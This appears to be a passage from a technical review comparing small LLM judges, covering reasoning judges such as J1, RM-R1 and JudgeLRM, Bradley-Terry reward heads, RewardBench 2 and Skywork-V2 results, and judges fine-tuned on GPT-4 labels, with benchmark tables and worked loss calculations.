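Llama 3.1 8B wrote its explanations only because the prompt asked for them. Some newer models have a thinking mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering because their training rewarded it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tests this mode in three Qwen 3 models, all smaller than the 7B-to-13B range. Each model compared the two responses in each RewardBench pair in both orders, with thinking on and off.

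| Category | 1.7B, thinking off | 1.7B, thinking on | 4B, thinking off | 4B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.5% | 93.0% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 46.6% | 60.1% | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 71.6% | 71.7% | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Mathematics and coding | 65.8% | 86.9% | 77.1% | 96.1% |
| Average | 67.6% | 77.9% | 79.1% | 89.7% |

Thinking raised the average by about ten points in both models, with the largest gains in mathematics and coding. The 0.6-billion-parameter model gained ten points too, but stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety.

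The 4-billion-parameter model needed 1.8 times as much computation with thinking on. Seven example judgments in the prompt raised its accuracy by only 4.5 points but took eight times as much computation. Taking the majority of three votes added less than one point. A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about six points and took 1.4 times as much computation, but it requires a stronger model. Computation here means the number of arithmetic operations. Generating tokens is slower than reading them, so thinking probably increases running time more than computation.

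Safety was the exception, where a rubric written for that kind of question raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% when it used thinking. The rubric described what a proper refusal looks like and penalised refusals of harmless requests. This is encouraging for judging by written principles, but the researchers wrote separate rubrics for each part of RewardBench, so the rubrics may have been fitted closely to the test.

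Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts less sensitive to irrelevant changes. Swapping the two responses changed 16.6% of its verdicts with thinking off and 8.7% with thinking on. Thinking made its verdicts more consistent, too, when the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one response, or when another model had padded the worse response. In the padding test, thinking raised consistency from 73.9% to 83.5%.

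These results conflict with those of Wang and colleagues less than they seem to. In both studies, reasoning helped a judge choose between two responses. The Qwen 3 experiment didn't include pointwise scoring or use the probabilities behind a verdict, so it can't show whether thinking beats an expected score.

Norman and colleagues' figures seem to understate what Qwen 3 8B can do. With thinking off or kept short, it scored 82.9% on RewardBench, lower than the 89.7% the 4-billion-parameter model scored with thinking on. The prompts and averaging methods differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

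### Rewarding correct verdicts

A developer can also train a model to reason specifically about judging. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained Llama 3.1 8B this way without any human preference labels:

1. They built 22,000 pairs in which the better response was known in advance. For 17,000 prompts from real users, a language model altered the instruction and answered the altered version, and that answer became the worse response. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response was a solution with the wrong final answer.
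2. They put each pair into the training data in both orders.
3. The judge wrote five judgments of each prompt, with some randomness. Each contained its reasoning followed by a verdict.
4. A judgment earned a reward of 1 if its verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. In one version, the judge earned the reward only if it was right in both orders.
5. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compared each reward with the average for its group and updated the model.

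In its usual form, GRPO calculates how much to reinforce each attempt as follows:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of five verdicts are right, the average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each right judgment has an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. Training then makes every token of the right judgments, including the reasoning, more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If all five verdicts are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group.

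The reward depends only on the verdict, so bad reasoning that reaches the right verdict gets the same reward as good reasoning. For example, the 14-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a similar judge, correctly preferred one of two lists of sickle-cell disease symptoms, but its reasoning relied partly on the claim that vision loss is untypical of the disease, which can in fact damage the retina.

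### How much the training helped

The table compares J1 with the untrained Llama 3.1 8B. PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) has one part based on people's votes and another on questions with checkable answers.

| Test | What the labels record | Llama 3.1 8B | J1 8B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | People's votes | 56.4% | 60.3% | 3.9 |
| PPE Correctness | Checkable answers | 54.7% | 59.2% | 4.5 |
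| JudgeBench, right in both orders | Checkable answers | 32.3% | 42.0% | 9.7 |
| FollowBenchEval, right in both orders | Whether the response meets set constraints | 30.2% | 48.3% | 18.1 |
| RM-Bench | Subtle errors, in varied styles | 54.0% | 73.4% | 19.4 |
| RewardBench | Mixed | 69.5% | 85.7% | 16.2 |

On RewardBench, J1 gained 34.2 points on hard chat and 21.2 on safety, but only 9.2 on mathematics and coding, where answers can be checked. Many of the hard chat pairs contain a response written for a slightly different instruction, and the researchers made most of J1's training pairs the same way. That similarity may explain part of the gain, and the small improvement on people's votes suggests that J1 learned less about general preferences.

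RewardBench also makes J1 look stronger in other ways. Whitehouse and colleagues used it to select their final model. Wang and colleagues got 79.3% on it from the untrained Llama 3.1 8B by using expected scores without reasoning, so J1's advantage over the best simple method is about six points rather than sixteen.

On checkable questions, the gain depended on how hard they were. J1 gained 9.3 points on the general exam questions in PPE Correctness and 7.1 on mathematics, but only 1.8 on graduate-level science. It was right 53.2% of the time on the science questions, probably because it couldn't solve many of them itself. The untrained Llama 3.3 70B still scored higher than J1 8B on PPE Correctness, with 65.7%.

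JudgeBench is the closest of these tests to self-judging, because GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair. Averaged over the two response orders, accuracy rose only from 54.9% to 57.3%, a difference that could be due to chance with 350 pairs. Most of the 9.7-point gain in the table came from the judge contradicting itself less often when the responses were swapped. J1's much larger gain on RM-Bench is more encouraging, since that set also tests subtle differences. The errors in RM-Bench may be easier for an 8-billion-parameter model to find once it looks for them.

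On PPE Correctness, rewarding the judge only when it was right in both response orders reduced the share of verdicts that flipped from 36.8% to 28.7%, but average accuracy stayed at about 58%. Discarding inconsistent pairs had the same limitation.

#### Scoring with a trained judge

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that scores one response at a time. They used the same training pairs and rewarded it when it gave the better response the higher score. On PPE Correctness, it ordered 53.8% of pairs correctly and gave equal scores in 9.4%, compared with 42.9% and 25.1% for the untrained model. If ties count as half correct, the gain is only about three points.

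Averaging 32 scores for each response raised the trained judge's accuracy to 60.7%. This fits the idea that one explanation captures only part of a judge's assessment, and that sampling many recovers more of it. However, much of the improvement came from breaking ties, and generating 32 written judgments per response takes a lot of compute for that gain.

### Whether the reasoning itself helps

A judge trained to reason learns from thousands of labelled pairs, and that training alone might explain its improvement, even without written reasoning. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, tested this possibility with Qwen2.5-32B. Their judges first learn to imitate reasoning written by stronger models, then go through reinforcement learning. If a question has a definite answer, the judge solves it before looking for errors; for other prompts, it writes a weighted rubric.

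The untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8% on RewardBench. Training it to give only the verdict raised this to 90.9%, and the full reasoning method reached 91.4%, so reasoning added only 0.5 points. It added more on the other two test sets, with gains of 3.7 points on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB, another collection of preference comparisons. The researchers found that larger models gained more from their method, so these figures may overstate the benefit for a small judge.

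The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 85.2% on RewardBench, 70.2% on RM-Bench and 66.4% on RMB. A version that started from a model specialised in reasoning scored slightly higher on RM-Bench (72.4%) but much lower on RMB (55.1%), so strong general reasoning doesn't guarantee good judgment of ordinary conversation.

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100,000 pairs, which GPT-4 had scored. The table shows agreement with human labels and with GPT-4's labels.

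| Judge | Agreement with people | Agreement with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 64.0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| JudgeLRM 7B | 78.3% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 68.5% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 70.6% | 83.6% |
| JudgeLRM 3B | 77.7% | 83.7% |

Reinforcement learning improved agreement with people by five to seven points over fine-tuning, but improved agreement with GPT-4 only slightly. In the 7-billion-parameter model, its advantage over fine-tuning was largest for the kinds of question that most often required reasoning. The gain in macro-F1 was 4.5 points where 29% of the items required reasoning, and there was no gain where only 7% did. This pattern is based on only five groups of questions.

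JudgeLRM's training rewarded it for putting the responses in the right order, matching GPT-4's scores and separating the two responses by at least as much as GPT-4 did. Without the last two rewards, agreement with people fell from 78.3% to 75.8%. Adding a reward for longer reasoning left agreement unchanged and lowered macro-F1 by about four points, so length alone wasn't what helped.

JudgeLRM gave the same verdict after the responses swapped places 84.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the untrained model. But its remaining inconsistent verdicts were more one-sided. They favoured the second position by a net 4.7 points, while the untrained model's favoured the first by 3.0.

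The human-labelled comparisons include responses from weak early models such as Pythia, and JudgeLRM did less well on other benchmarks. Chen, Li and colleagues found that it scored 75.2% on RewardBench and 53.1% on RMB, well below their own 7-billion-parameter judge.

### Using a reasoning judge in training

J1 generates about 500 tokens per pairwise judgment, so comparing every pair of four responses in both orders takes about 6,000 tokens per prompt. Computing an expected score for each response without reasoning takes only four tokens. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) attributes a large part of the computation in reinforcement learning with the strongest judges to sampling long critiques many times. *CAMEL* (2026) describes a judge that reflects further only when its confidence is low, which should save computation on easy pairs.

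Reasoning before the verdict may be worth the extra computation if it makes the judge harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with ordinary judges earned steadily higher rewards from those judges, but a stronger reference judge began to rate them lower. With reasoning judges, longer reasoning produced better models.

The reasoning judges provided that benefit only after learning from the reference judge's own reasoning, and reinforcement learning alone was not enough. J1 shows that reinforcement learning alone can improve a small judge's test scores, but Whitehouse and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained on J1's verdicts would improve.

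## Reward heads compared with prompted judging

A reward head outputs a numerical score directly, whereas the judges described so far give their verdicts in words or through the probabilities of words. To make one, a developer replaces a language model's next-token prediction layer with a layer that outputs a single score, then trains the modified model on preference pairs. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best reward heads match reference labels far more often than prompted judges do. But training them requires many thousands of labelled pairs, and the criteria they learn are hard to change afterwards.

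### From a pair of responses to a score

At each token it processes, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 entries, and the last layer turns it into a score for each of about 128,000 possible next tokens. A reward head turns the same list into one score by multiplying each entry by a weight and adding up the results. Lambert describes the usual arrangement, in which the head uses the list at the final token, after the network has processed the prompt and the whole response. Training normally adjusts the entire network along with the head.

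Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x. The standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into a probability that the chosen response is better:

P = sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

loss = −log P

Suppose the network gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7. The difference is 0.5, so P is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. Training raises the first score and lowers the second, with a gradient of magnitude 1 − P, or 0.38, for each score. Once the scores reach 2.7 and −0.3, the difference is 3, P is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05, so the pair has little further effect on training.

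If the label is wrong and the network already scores the better response 3 points higher, P is 0.05, the loss is 3.05 and the force is 0.95. As with DPO, a wrong label exerts the most force on a network that has learned to order the responses correctly.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't show that the first response is better. This is harmless in the self-judging loop, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to keep every response that scores above a fixed threshold.

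The loss also does not account for how much better the chosen response was. Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin to the formula that required a larger score gap when one response was clearly better, but Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team dropped it because the benefit shrank as they scaled up. If people rank several responses to a prompt, the resulting pairs should go into the same training batch. Four ranked responses give six overlapping pairs, and spreading them across batches makes the network overfit to that prompt.

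### What a developer gains and loses

A reward head needs no rubric and outputs a score directly instead of writing text, so no verdict has to be parsed. It scores each response separately, so the order of the responses can't bias the result, and comparing four responses takes only four scores. The network processes each response once, which takes about as much compute as an expected score without reasoning.

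With a reward head, a developer can't read why a response got a low score. This is a smaller loss than it seems, because the written rationales in *PRIMEAPE* usually supported the judge's verdict even when the verdict was wrong.

A reward head almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, which makes it easy to build preference pairs but also means that it ranks responses of equal quality. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A good reward model should score all seven above any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among the right ones. Developers can apply the same idea by discarding pairs whose scores are close.

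### Results on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the older test set of the same name and compared reward heads with, among others, the rewards implied by DPO-trained models (see the section on self-rewarding and meta-rewarding). The test set's successor is harder. Outside the ties category, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, so guessing is right only 25% of the time. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from previously unpublished real conversations.

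The table shows two reward heads that Malik and colleagues trained, two from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and two large commercial models from 2025 used as prompted judges. The researchers had the prompted judges both pick the best of four responses and rate each response, and kept the better result.

| Judge | Average | Mathematics | Factuality | Safety | Precise instructions | Ties | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
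| Head on Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 61.7 | 74.3 | 89.6 | 44.4 | 76.4 | 90.7 |
| Head on Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3 | 71.6 | 74.7 | 79.8 | 44.4 | 87.6 | 81.4 |
| Skywork-V2 on Qwen 3 8B | 78.4 | 77.0 | 79.9 | 94.0 | 50.0 | 72.9 | 96.4 |
| Skywork-V2 on Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 66.3 | 81.2 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 79.5 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 88.1 | 61.9 | 81.1 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted | 76.5 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 89.5 | 41.9 | 83.7 | 86.2 |

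An 8-billion-parameter model with a reward head had the highest average score on the list, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points higher in mathematics, where working through the problem helps. The "precise instructions" category covers constraints such as answering without the letter u, and the "focus" category tests whether a response stays on the question.

Models usually score about 20 points lower here than on the first RewardBench, but much of that drop comes from having to pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two. A judge that is right on 90% of pairs, with independent errors, would rank the good response above all three bad ones only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. A 2024 Skywork head on Llama 3.1 8B scored 93.1% on RewardBench, which on the same assumption would become 81% with four responses. Its actual score was 71.8%, so the new content accounts for perhaps nine of the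 21 points it lost. A self-judge also chooses the best of four responses, but it wrote all four itself.

### The same network with and without a head

The leading entries on RewardBench 2 include no small prompted judge, so the next table uses other test sets to compare four judges of equal size, all based on Llama 3.1 8B. The figures for the prompted judge and for J1, the reasoning judge from the previous section, are from Whitehouse and colleagues. The figures for the reward heads are from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

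| Test | Prompted | J1 | Skywork head, 2024 | Skywork-V2 head, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 69.5% | 85.7% | 93.1% | 96.4% |
| PPE Preference (people's votes) | 56.4% | 60.3% | 62.2% | 77.3% |
| PPE Correctness | 54.7% | 59.2% | 62.5% | 83.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.0% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 92.8% |
| JudgeBench | 54.9% | 57.3% | 62.9% | 80.0% |

The JudgeBench figures for the two text-writing judges are averages over both response orders. This makes the comparison with a reward head fairer, because response order doesn't affect a head's scores. With expected scores, the prompted judge would do better on RewardBench than the table shows.

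The 2024 head scored far higher than the prompted judge on RewardBench, but its lead was much smaller elsewhere, and J1 beat it by almost nine points on RM-Bench. The 2025 head has the same kind of output layer and uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so its large improvement over the 2024 head seems to come from the training data.

#### Agreement with people

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested prompted judges and reward heads on response pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a public set of human judgments, in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. On the 3,004 pairs that both kinds could judge, prompted Qwen 3 8B agreed with the human label 73.7% of the time, and the Skywork-V2 head built on the same model agreed 80.3%. By the formula 2p − 1, where p is the agreement rate, using the head raises the remaining training signal from 0.47 to 0.61. Prompted Qwen2.5-7B reached 68.2% agreement, and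 the head that Malik and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B reached 83.1%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a large prompted judge, scored 86.8%, higher than any of the heads. The selection of pairs may have helped it. The researchers edited the responses to add misleading features, then dropped every pair on which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the human label. This filter probably removed many ambiguous pairs, and it favours judges that tend to agree with Gemini.

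Position bias is one reason for the prompted judge's lower score. On another 500 pairs, Qwen 3 8B was right 86.4% of the time when the better response came first. Moving that response to second place reversed 45.8% of those correct verdicts, so the judge's accuracy in that order was at most about 60%. A reward head avoids this error, though it can still favour long or attractively formatted responses (see the section on judge models fine-tuned on labels from stronger models).

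### When the test resembles the training data

High scores on the first RewardBench are weak evidence of a reward model's quality. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of its top 20 models directly or indirectly used the same base model or very similar training data. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, results on newer test sets did not consistently improve. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE tests, found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with lower quality in the language models trained with them.

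The Skywork-V2 results deserve some of the same suspicion. The 26 million training pairs come from more than 40 public sources, and PPE Correctness takes its questions from well-known public tests. If the training data contain pairs about the same questions, the network may have learned the answers rather than how to judge them. Its lead also looks large on PPE Preference, which is based on people's votes. The head on Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.3%, while GPT-4o, the best of the prompted and generative judges in the comparison, scored 67.7%. Neither the public sources nor the size of the lead establishes that the training and test data overlap.

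RewardBench 2 is better protected, because most of its prompts were new and it appeared after Liu and colleagues had run their early experiments. On that set, the Skywork-V2 head beat the head that Malik and colleagues trained on the same base model by 11 points, so a good part of the improvement is probably real. The human-labelled comparison also has a safeguard, because Malik and colleagues trained the highest-scoring of the seven heads on two collections from 2024, before HelpSteer3 existed.

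#### Unfamiliar tasks

Reward heads do worst where their training data are of little help. In the "precise instructions" category, whose constraints come from a new list, both heads that Malik and colleagues trained scored only 44.4%. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, the 2024 Skywork head scored 49.3%, no better than guessing. The 2025 heads scored 86.5% when built on Llama 3.1 8B and 70.1% when built on Qwen 3 8B.

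The choice of data also determines which qualities a head can judge. Malik and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on two collections, separately and together. The first, called the Tulu mix, has 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o labelled. The second has 80,000 pairs that Skywork selected from existing datasets.

| Training data | Average | Factuality | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu mix | 69.4 | 75.4 | 86.7 | 76.2 |
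| Skywork pairs | 70.5 | 62.5 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Both | 72.8 | 74.3 | 89.6 | 90.7 |

More data can't make up for everything the underlying model lacks. In mathematics, heads on Qwen2.5-7B reached 71.6%, compared with 69.9% for a head on Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen2.5-7B is good at mathematics, and its head can draw on that knowledge. If a model can't solve a kind of problem, a head on it is likely to judge answers to that problem poorly, just as a prompted self-judge would.

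### Using the scores to train a model

Malik and colleagues also ran a test close to self-judging. They had Tulu 3 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned by the Allen Institute for AI, write 16 responses to each prompt, and had each of 113 reward models pick the best one. Across those models, the average RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picks. The benchmark therefore seems to be a good guide to how well a reward model chooses among one small model's responses. However, the reward models varied widely in quality, so the correlation is weaker evidence that the benchmark can distinguish between two good ones.

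Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which repeatedly generates responses and reinforces those with high scores. The model initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and DPO training on the same preference data raised that to 60.3. With PPO, every decent reward model led to about the same result as DPO, even though their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

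Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different starting point than the model in training, for example Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of Tulu 3 8B. It also dropped when the reward model had learned from a different set of prompts. For reinforcement learning, a developer may therefore do better to train a head on a copy of their own model than to download the highest-scoring one. It is unknown whether the same holds for building DPO pairs, since the experiment used reward models only for PPO and for picking the best response.

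### Verdict tokens and written critiques

In 2024, several groups tried to combine a head's training with a language model's ability to write. Mahan and colleagues, in *Generative Reward Models*, and Zhang and colleagues, in *Generative Verifiers*, kept the layer that predicts words and trained the model to give the right verdict token, whose probability serves as the score. This is the "Yes" probability from the section on scoring formats, except that the model is trained to give the verdict and can reason first.

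Ankner and colleagues, in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, kept the reward head but had the model write a critique first. The head then scores the response using both the response and the critique. This lets the model work out an answer before scoring, but it has to generate a few hundred tokens for each score.

Later work mostly moved to judges trained with reinforcement learning to reason before writing a verdict, such as J1, RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM. DeepSeek-GRM, which has 27 billion parameters and writes its critiques and scores as text, scored 88.5% on RewardBench and 60.4% on PPE Correctness. With a second reward model selecting which critiques to count, it reached 90.4% and 63.2%. The Skywork-V2 heads beat DeepSeek-GRM on both tests with less than a third of its parameters.

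In his 2026 textbook, Lambert still describes generative reward models as generally behind ordinary ones on tests of this kind. That fits the results for small judges, but large judges that write their reasoning can be stronger where a problem can be worked out step by step. On JudgeBench, Liu and colleagues compared their best standard head, on Llama 3.1 8B, with OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting:

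| Subject | Skywork-V2 head | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 76.6% | 67.5% |
| Reasoning | 75.5% | 89.8% |
| Mathematics | 89.3% | 87.5% |
| Coding | 78.6% | 100.0% |

The gap in mathematics is only one pair. The gaps in reasoning and coding are much larger, and a head that outputs its score after one pass over the text cannot write out a program's steps.

### Judging by a new principle

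A developer can give a prompted judge a new principle by adding a sentence to its instructions, but an ordinary reward head learns its standards from its training pairs. In one RewardBench 2 item, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the response marked as correct is a refusal. A head that has learned this standard will score an answer lower than a refusal. If the developer thinks the request is acceptable, they have to collect pairs that reflect that view and retrain the head.

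Adding the principle to the head's input is unlikely to help on its own, because ordinary training doesn't reward the network for using it. SALMON, a method that Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the network on labels that depend on the principle in the input. A long, thorough response may win under "be comprehensive" and lose to a shorter one under "be concise", so the network must use the principle to predict both labels. Sun and colleagues used models with 70 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about an 8-billion-parameter head.

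LMUnit, a more recent model that judges by written criteria, breaks quality down into short plain-language tests and checks the response against them. Its 70- and 72-billion-parameter versions scored 80.5 and 82.1 on RewardBench 2, behind only the best Skywork-V2 head. They were especially good at factuality and at ties, where both scored about 90.

The evidence for small judges is less encouraging. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B did poorly at judging separate qualities in *PRIMEAPE*, so a model that accepts a principle may still apply it badly. Detailed instructions can help if they fit the task, as the safety rubric did for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) develops such instructions from examples. It sets aside 100 RewardBench 2 items from each of five categories to improve a written "skill", then gives the skill to a prompted judge along with the four responses.

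### Matching the judge to the supply of labels

A prompted judge is the practical choice when there are no labels or when standards change often. A few hundred human-labelled pairs are enough to check its accuracy roughly, but probably too few to train a good reward head. The smallest collection that Malik and colleagues used in full had 80,000 pairs, and training on only part of their collections made the heads worse.

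A developer without labels can also download a trained head, if the labels it was trained on reflect standards close to their own. This is probably the most accurate option at this size for choosing the best of several responses on helpfulness or correctness. It is no longer self-judging, because the judgments depend on labels from other people and models.

Someone with tens of thousands of response pairs can train a reward head on their own model. At Lambert's prices, labels for 80,000 pairs would cost at least $80,000 from people and less than $800 from GPT-4o. The cheaper labels work reasonably well, as the results for the Tulu mix show. Starting from an instruction-trained version of the model works better than starting from the base version. In Malik and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the best head scored 72.8 on RewardBench 2 with the instruction-trained version and 64.9 with the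 base version. A second pass through the data can also help, although the usual advice is to stop after one.

Past that point, the quality of the labels matters more than their number. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs, their reward head did not improve. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter head to beat the best earlier open head, which had 70 billion parameters. In a smaller experiment, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and filtering with people raised it by 2.3.

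Human annotators improved the reward head by 0.4 points when they worked only from the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each item, search engines and AI assistants.

Training a reward head on a small model's own verdicts seems the least promising use of the method, because the head would learn the judge's consistent mistakes along with its sound judgments. Liu and colleagues gained almost nothing from unguided labels even when strong language models produced them, and a small model's labels for its own responses would be worse.

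## Judge models fine-tuned on labels from stronger models

A developer can also train a small model to judge without replacing its output layer. The model trains on thousands of judgments written by a stronger model, called the teacher, and learns to write similar ones. These judges perform nearly as well as their teachers on material like their training data. Early ones performed much worse on other material, and newer ones have only partly closed the gap.

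### How JudgeLM learned to judge

*JudgeLM* (2023) describes a typical recipe, which produced judges with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters:

1. The researchers took prompts from public instruction datasets, such as Alpaca-GPT4 and Dolly-15K.
2. They collected responses to those prompts from 11 models, including Alpaca and Vicuna.
3. GPT-4 read two responses to a prompt, gave each a score and explained the scores.
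4. The researchers fine-tuned Vicuna to write the same scores and explanation.

JudgeLM writes its scores before its explanation, so the explanation can't improve the scores. A developer who only needs scores can stop the model before it writes the explanation. In one of the paper's speed tests, this cut the judging time from 50 minutes to 3.

To reduce position bias, the researchers also trained on pairs in swapped order. If GPT-4 scored two responses 8 and 5, the swapped example reverses the responses and lists the scores as 5 and 8. A model that always favours the first response is then wrong on one of the two versions.

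Some training examples include a reference answer so that the judge can check facts it doesn't know. But a judge that always has a reference during training may do badly without one. Removing the reference from a random share of the examples taught the model to judge both with and without one.

JudgeLM's best-known result is that it agrees with its teacher, GPT-4, more than 90% of the time. This measures how well the judge reproduces GPT-4's judgments, including the mistaken ones, and is only weak evidence of how well it agrees with people.

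### PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus

The table compares JudgeLM with other early judges.

| Judge | Base model | What it learned to do | Source of training labels | Source of labels in its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | Vicuna | Score two responses together | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| PandaLM | LLaMA | Choose between two | GPT-3.5 | People |
| Auto-J | Llama 2 Chat | Choose between two, or score one | People | People |
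| Prometheus | Llama 2 Chat | Score one response | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Prometheus 2 | Mistral or Mixtral | Choose between two, or score one | GPT-4 | Mostly people, for choosing |

Auto-J learned only partly from a stronger model. Its response pairs came from datasets that already recorded people's preferences, but GPT-4 wrote the critiques it learned to imitate.

Prometheus and its successor score responses using a rubric that the user writes. The user names a quality, such as politeness towards a customer, and describes what a response must do to earn each score from 1 to 5. This should make both models suitable for judging by written principles.

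*Prometheus 2* (2024) adds pairwise comparison by merging two models. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B to score single responses and another to compare pairs. They then combined the two copies' parameters. The simplest way to do this is a weighted average:

merged parameter = α × pointwise parameter + (1 − α) × pairwise parameter

With α at 0.5, a parameter that equals 0.20 in one copy and 0.30 in the other becomes 0.25. Averaging can work because both copies started from the same model and fine-tuning changed each only a little. The paper proposes merging as a more effective alternative to training one model on both tasks together.

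In their developers' own tests, the *Prometheus 2* models scored higher than earlier open judges on four sets of pairwise comparisons, and at least halved the gap to commercial models on sets unlike their training data. But in the independent tests described in the section on reasoning, Prometheus-2-7B's written verdicts on MT-Bench were barely better than guessing.

### What happens outside the training format

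Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, ran four of these judges, including the original Prometheus rather than Prometheus 2, on one another's test sets. The Prometheus column shows correlation with GPT-4's scores, and the other columns show the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference.

| Judge | JudgeLM's set (GPT-4 labels) | PandaLM's set (human labels) | Auto-J's set (human labels) | Prometheus's set (GPT-4 labels) | MT-Bench (human labels) |
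|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 | 48.7% |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 | 55.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 | 51.7% |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 | 53.2% |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 | 66.9% |

JudgeLM-7B scored within two points of GPT-4 on JudgeLM's own test set. It trailed GPT-4 by 8 points on PandaLM's set, 12 on Auto-J's and 18 on MT-Bench, whose conversations have several turns. The MT-Bench figures seem to count ties as a third label, so a score near 50% is better than guessing.

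The GPT-4 row shows that the GPT-4 version in this test matched the GPT-4 labels in JudgeLM's set only 84.2% of the time. A small judge like JudgeLM could hardly have done much better without learning the particular labeling patterns of the version that wrote the labels. Prometheus-13B seems to have done this, since it matched its teacher's scores more closely than the later GPT-4 did.

The fine-tuned judges did worst when the task changed. Prometheus-13B was trained to score one response at a time, and when Huang and colleagues asked it to choose between two, it was right on 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs. When they had it score each response separately and compared the scores, it was right on 54.2%. The judges did better on new data in a familiar format. Auto-J-13B even beat PandaLM-7B on PandaLM's own test set, although Auto-J is also the larger model.

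#### Attractive wrong answers

Huang and colleagues also used LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can detect that a response fails to follow the instruction. In its four adversarial sets, the wrong response is more fluent, longer or otherwise more attractive. The four small judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8% on these sets, and GPT-4 between 64.2% and 76.6%. On the ordinary pairs, the small judges scored 53% to 70% and GPT-4 scored 93.5%.

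Scores so far below 50% suggest that the judges relied on style, which points to the wrong answer in these sets. But the experiment didn't include the Vicuna and Llama models without judge training. They may have had the same weakness, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning caused it.

#### Judging one quality at a time

The next table shows accuracy on tests that each measure one quality. HaluEval tests whether a judge can spot invented facts, ToxicChat tests whether it can spot toxic messages, and SALAD-Bench tests whether it can pick the safer of two responses.

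| Test | Auto-J-13B | Prometheus-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions | 58.3% | 47.9% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 53.1% | 44.5% | 62.6% | 72.0% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 63.1% | 51.0% | 72.1% | 84.5% |
| ToxicChat | 87.4% | 77.1% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| SALAD-Bench | 86.9% | – | 95.5% | 98.8% |

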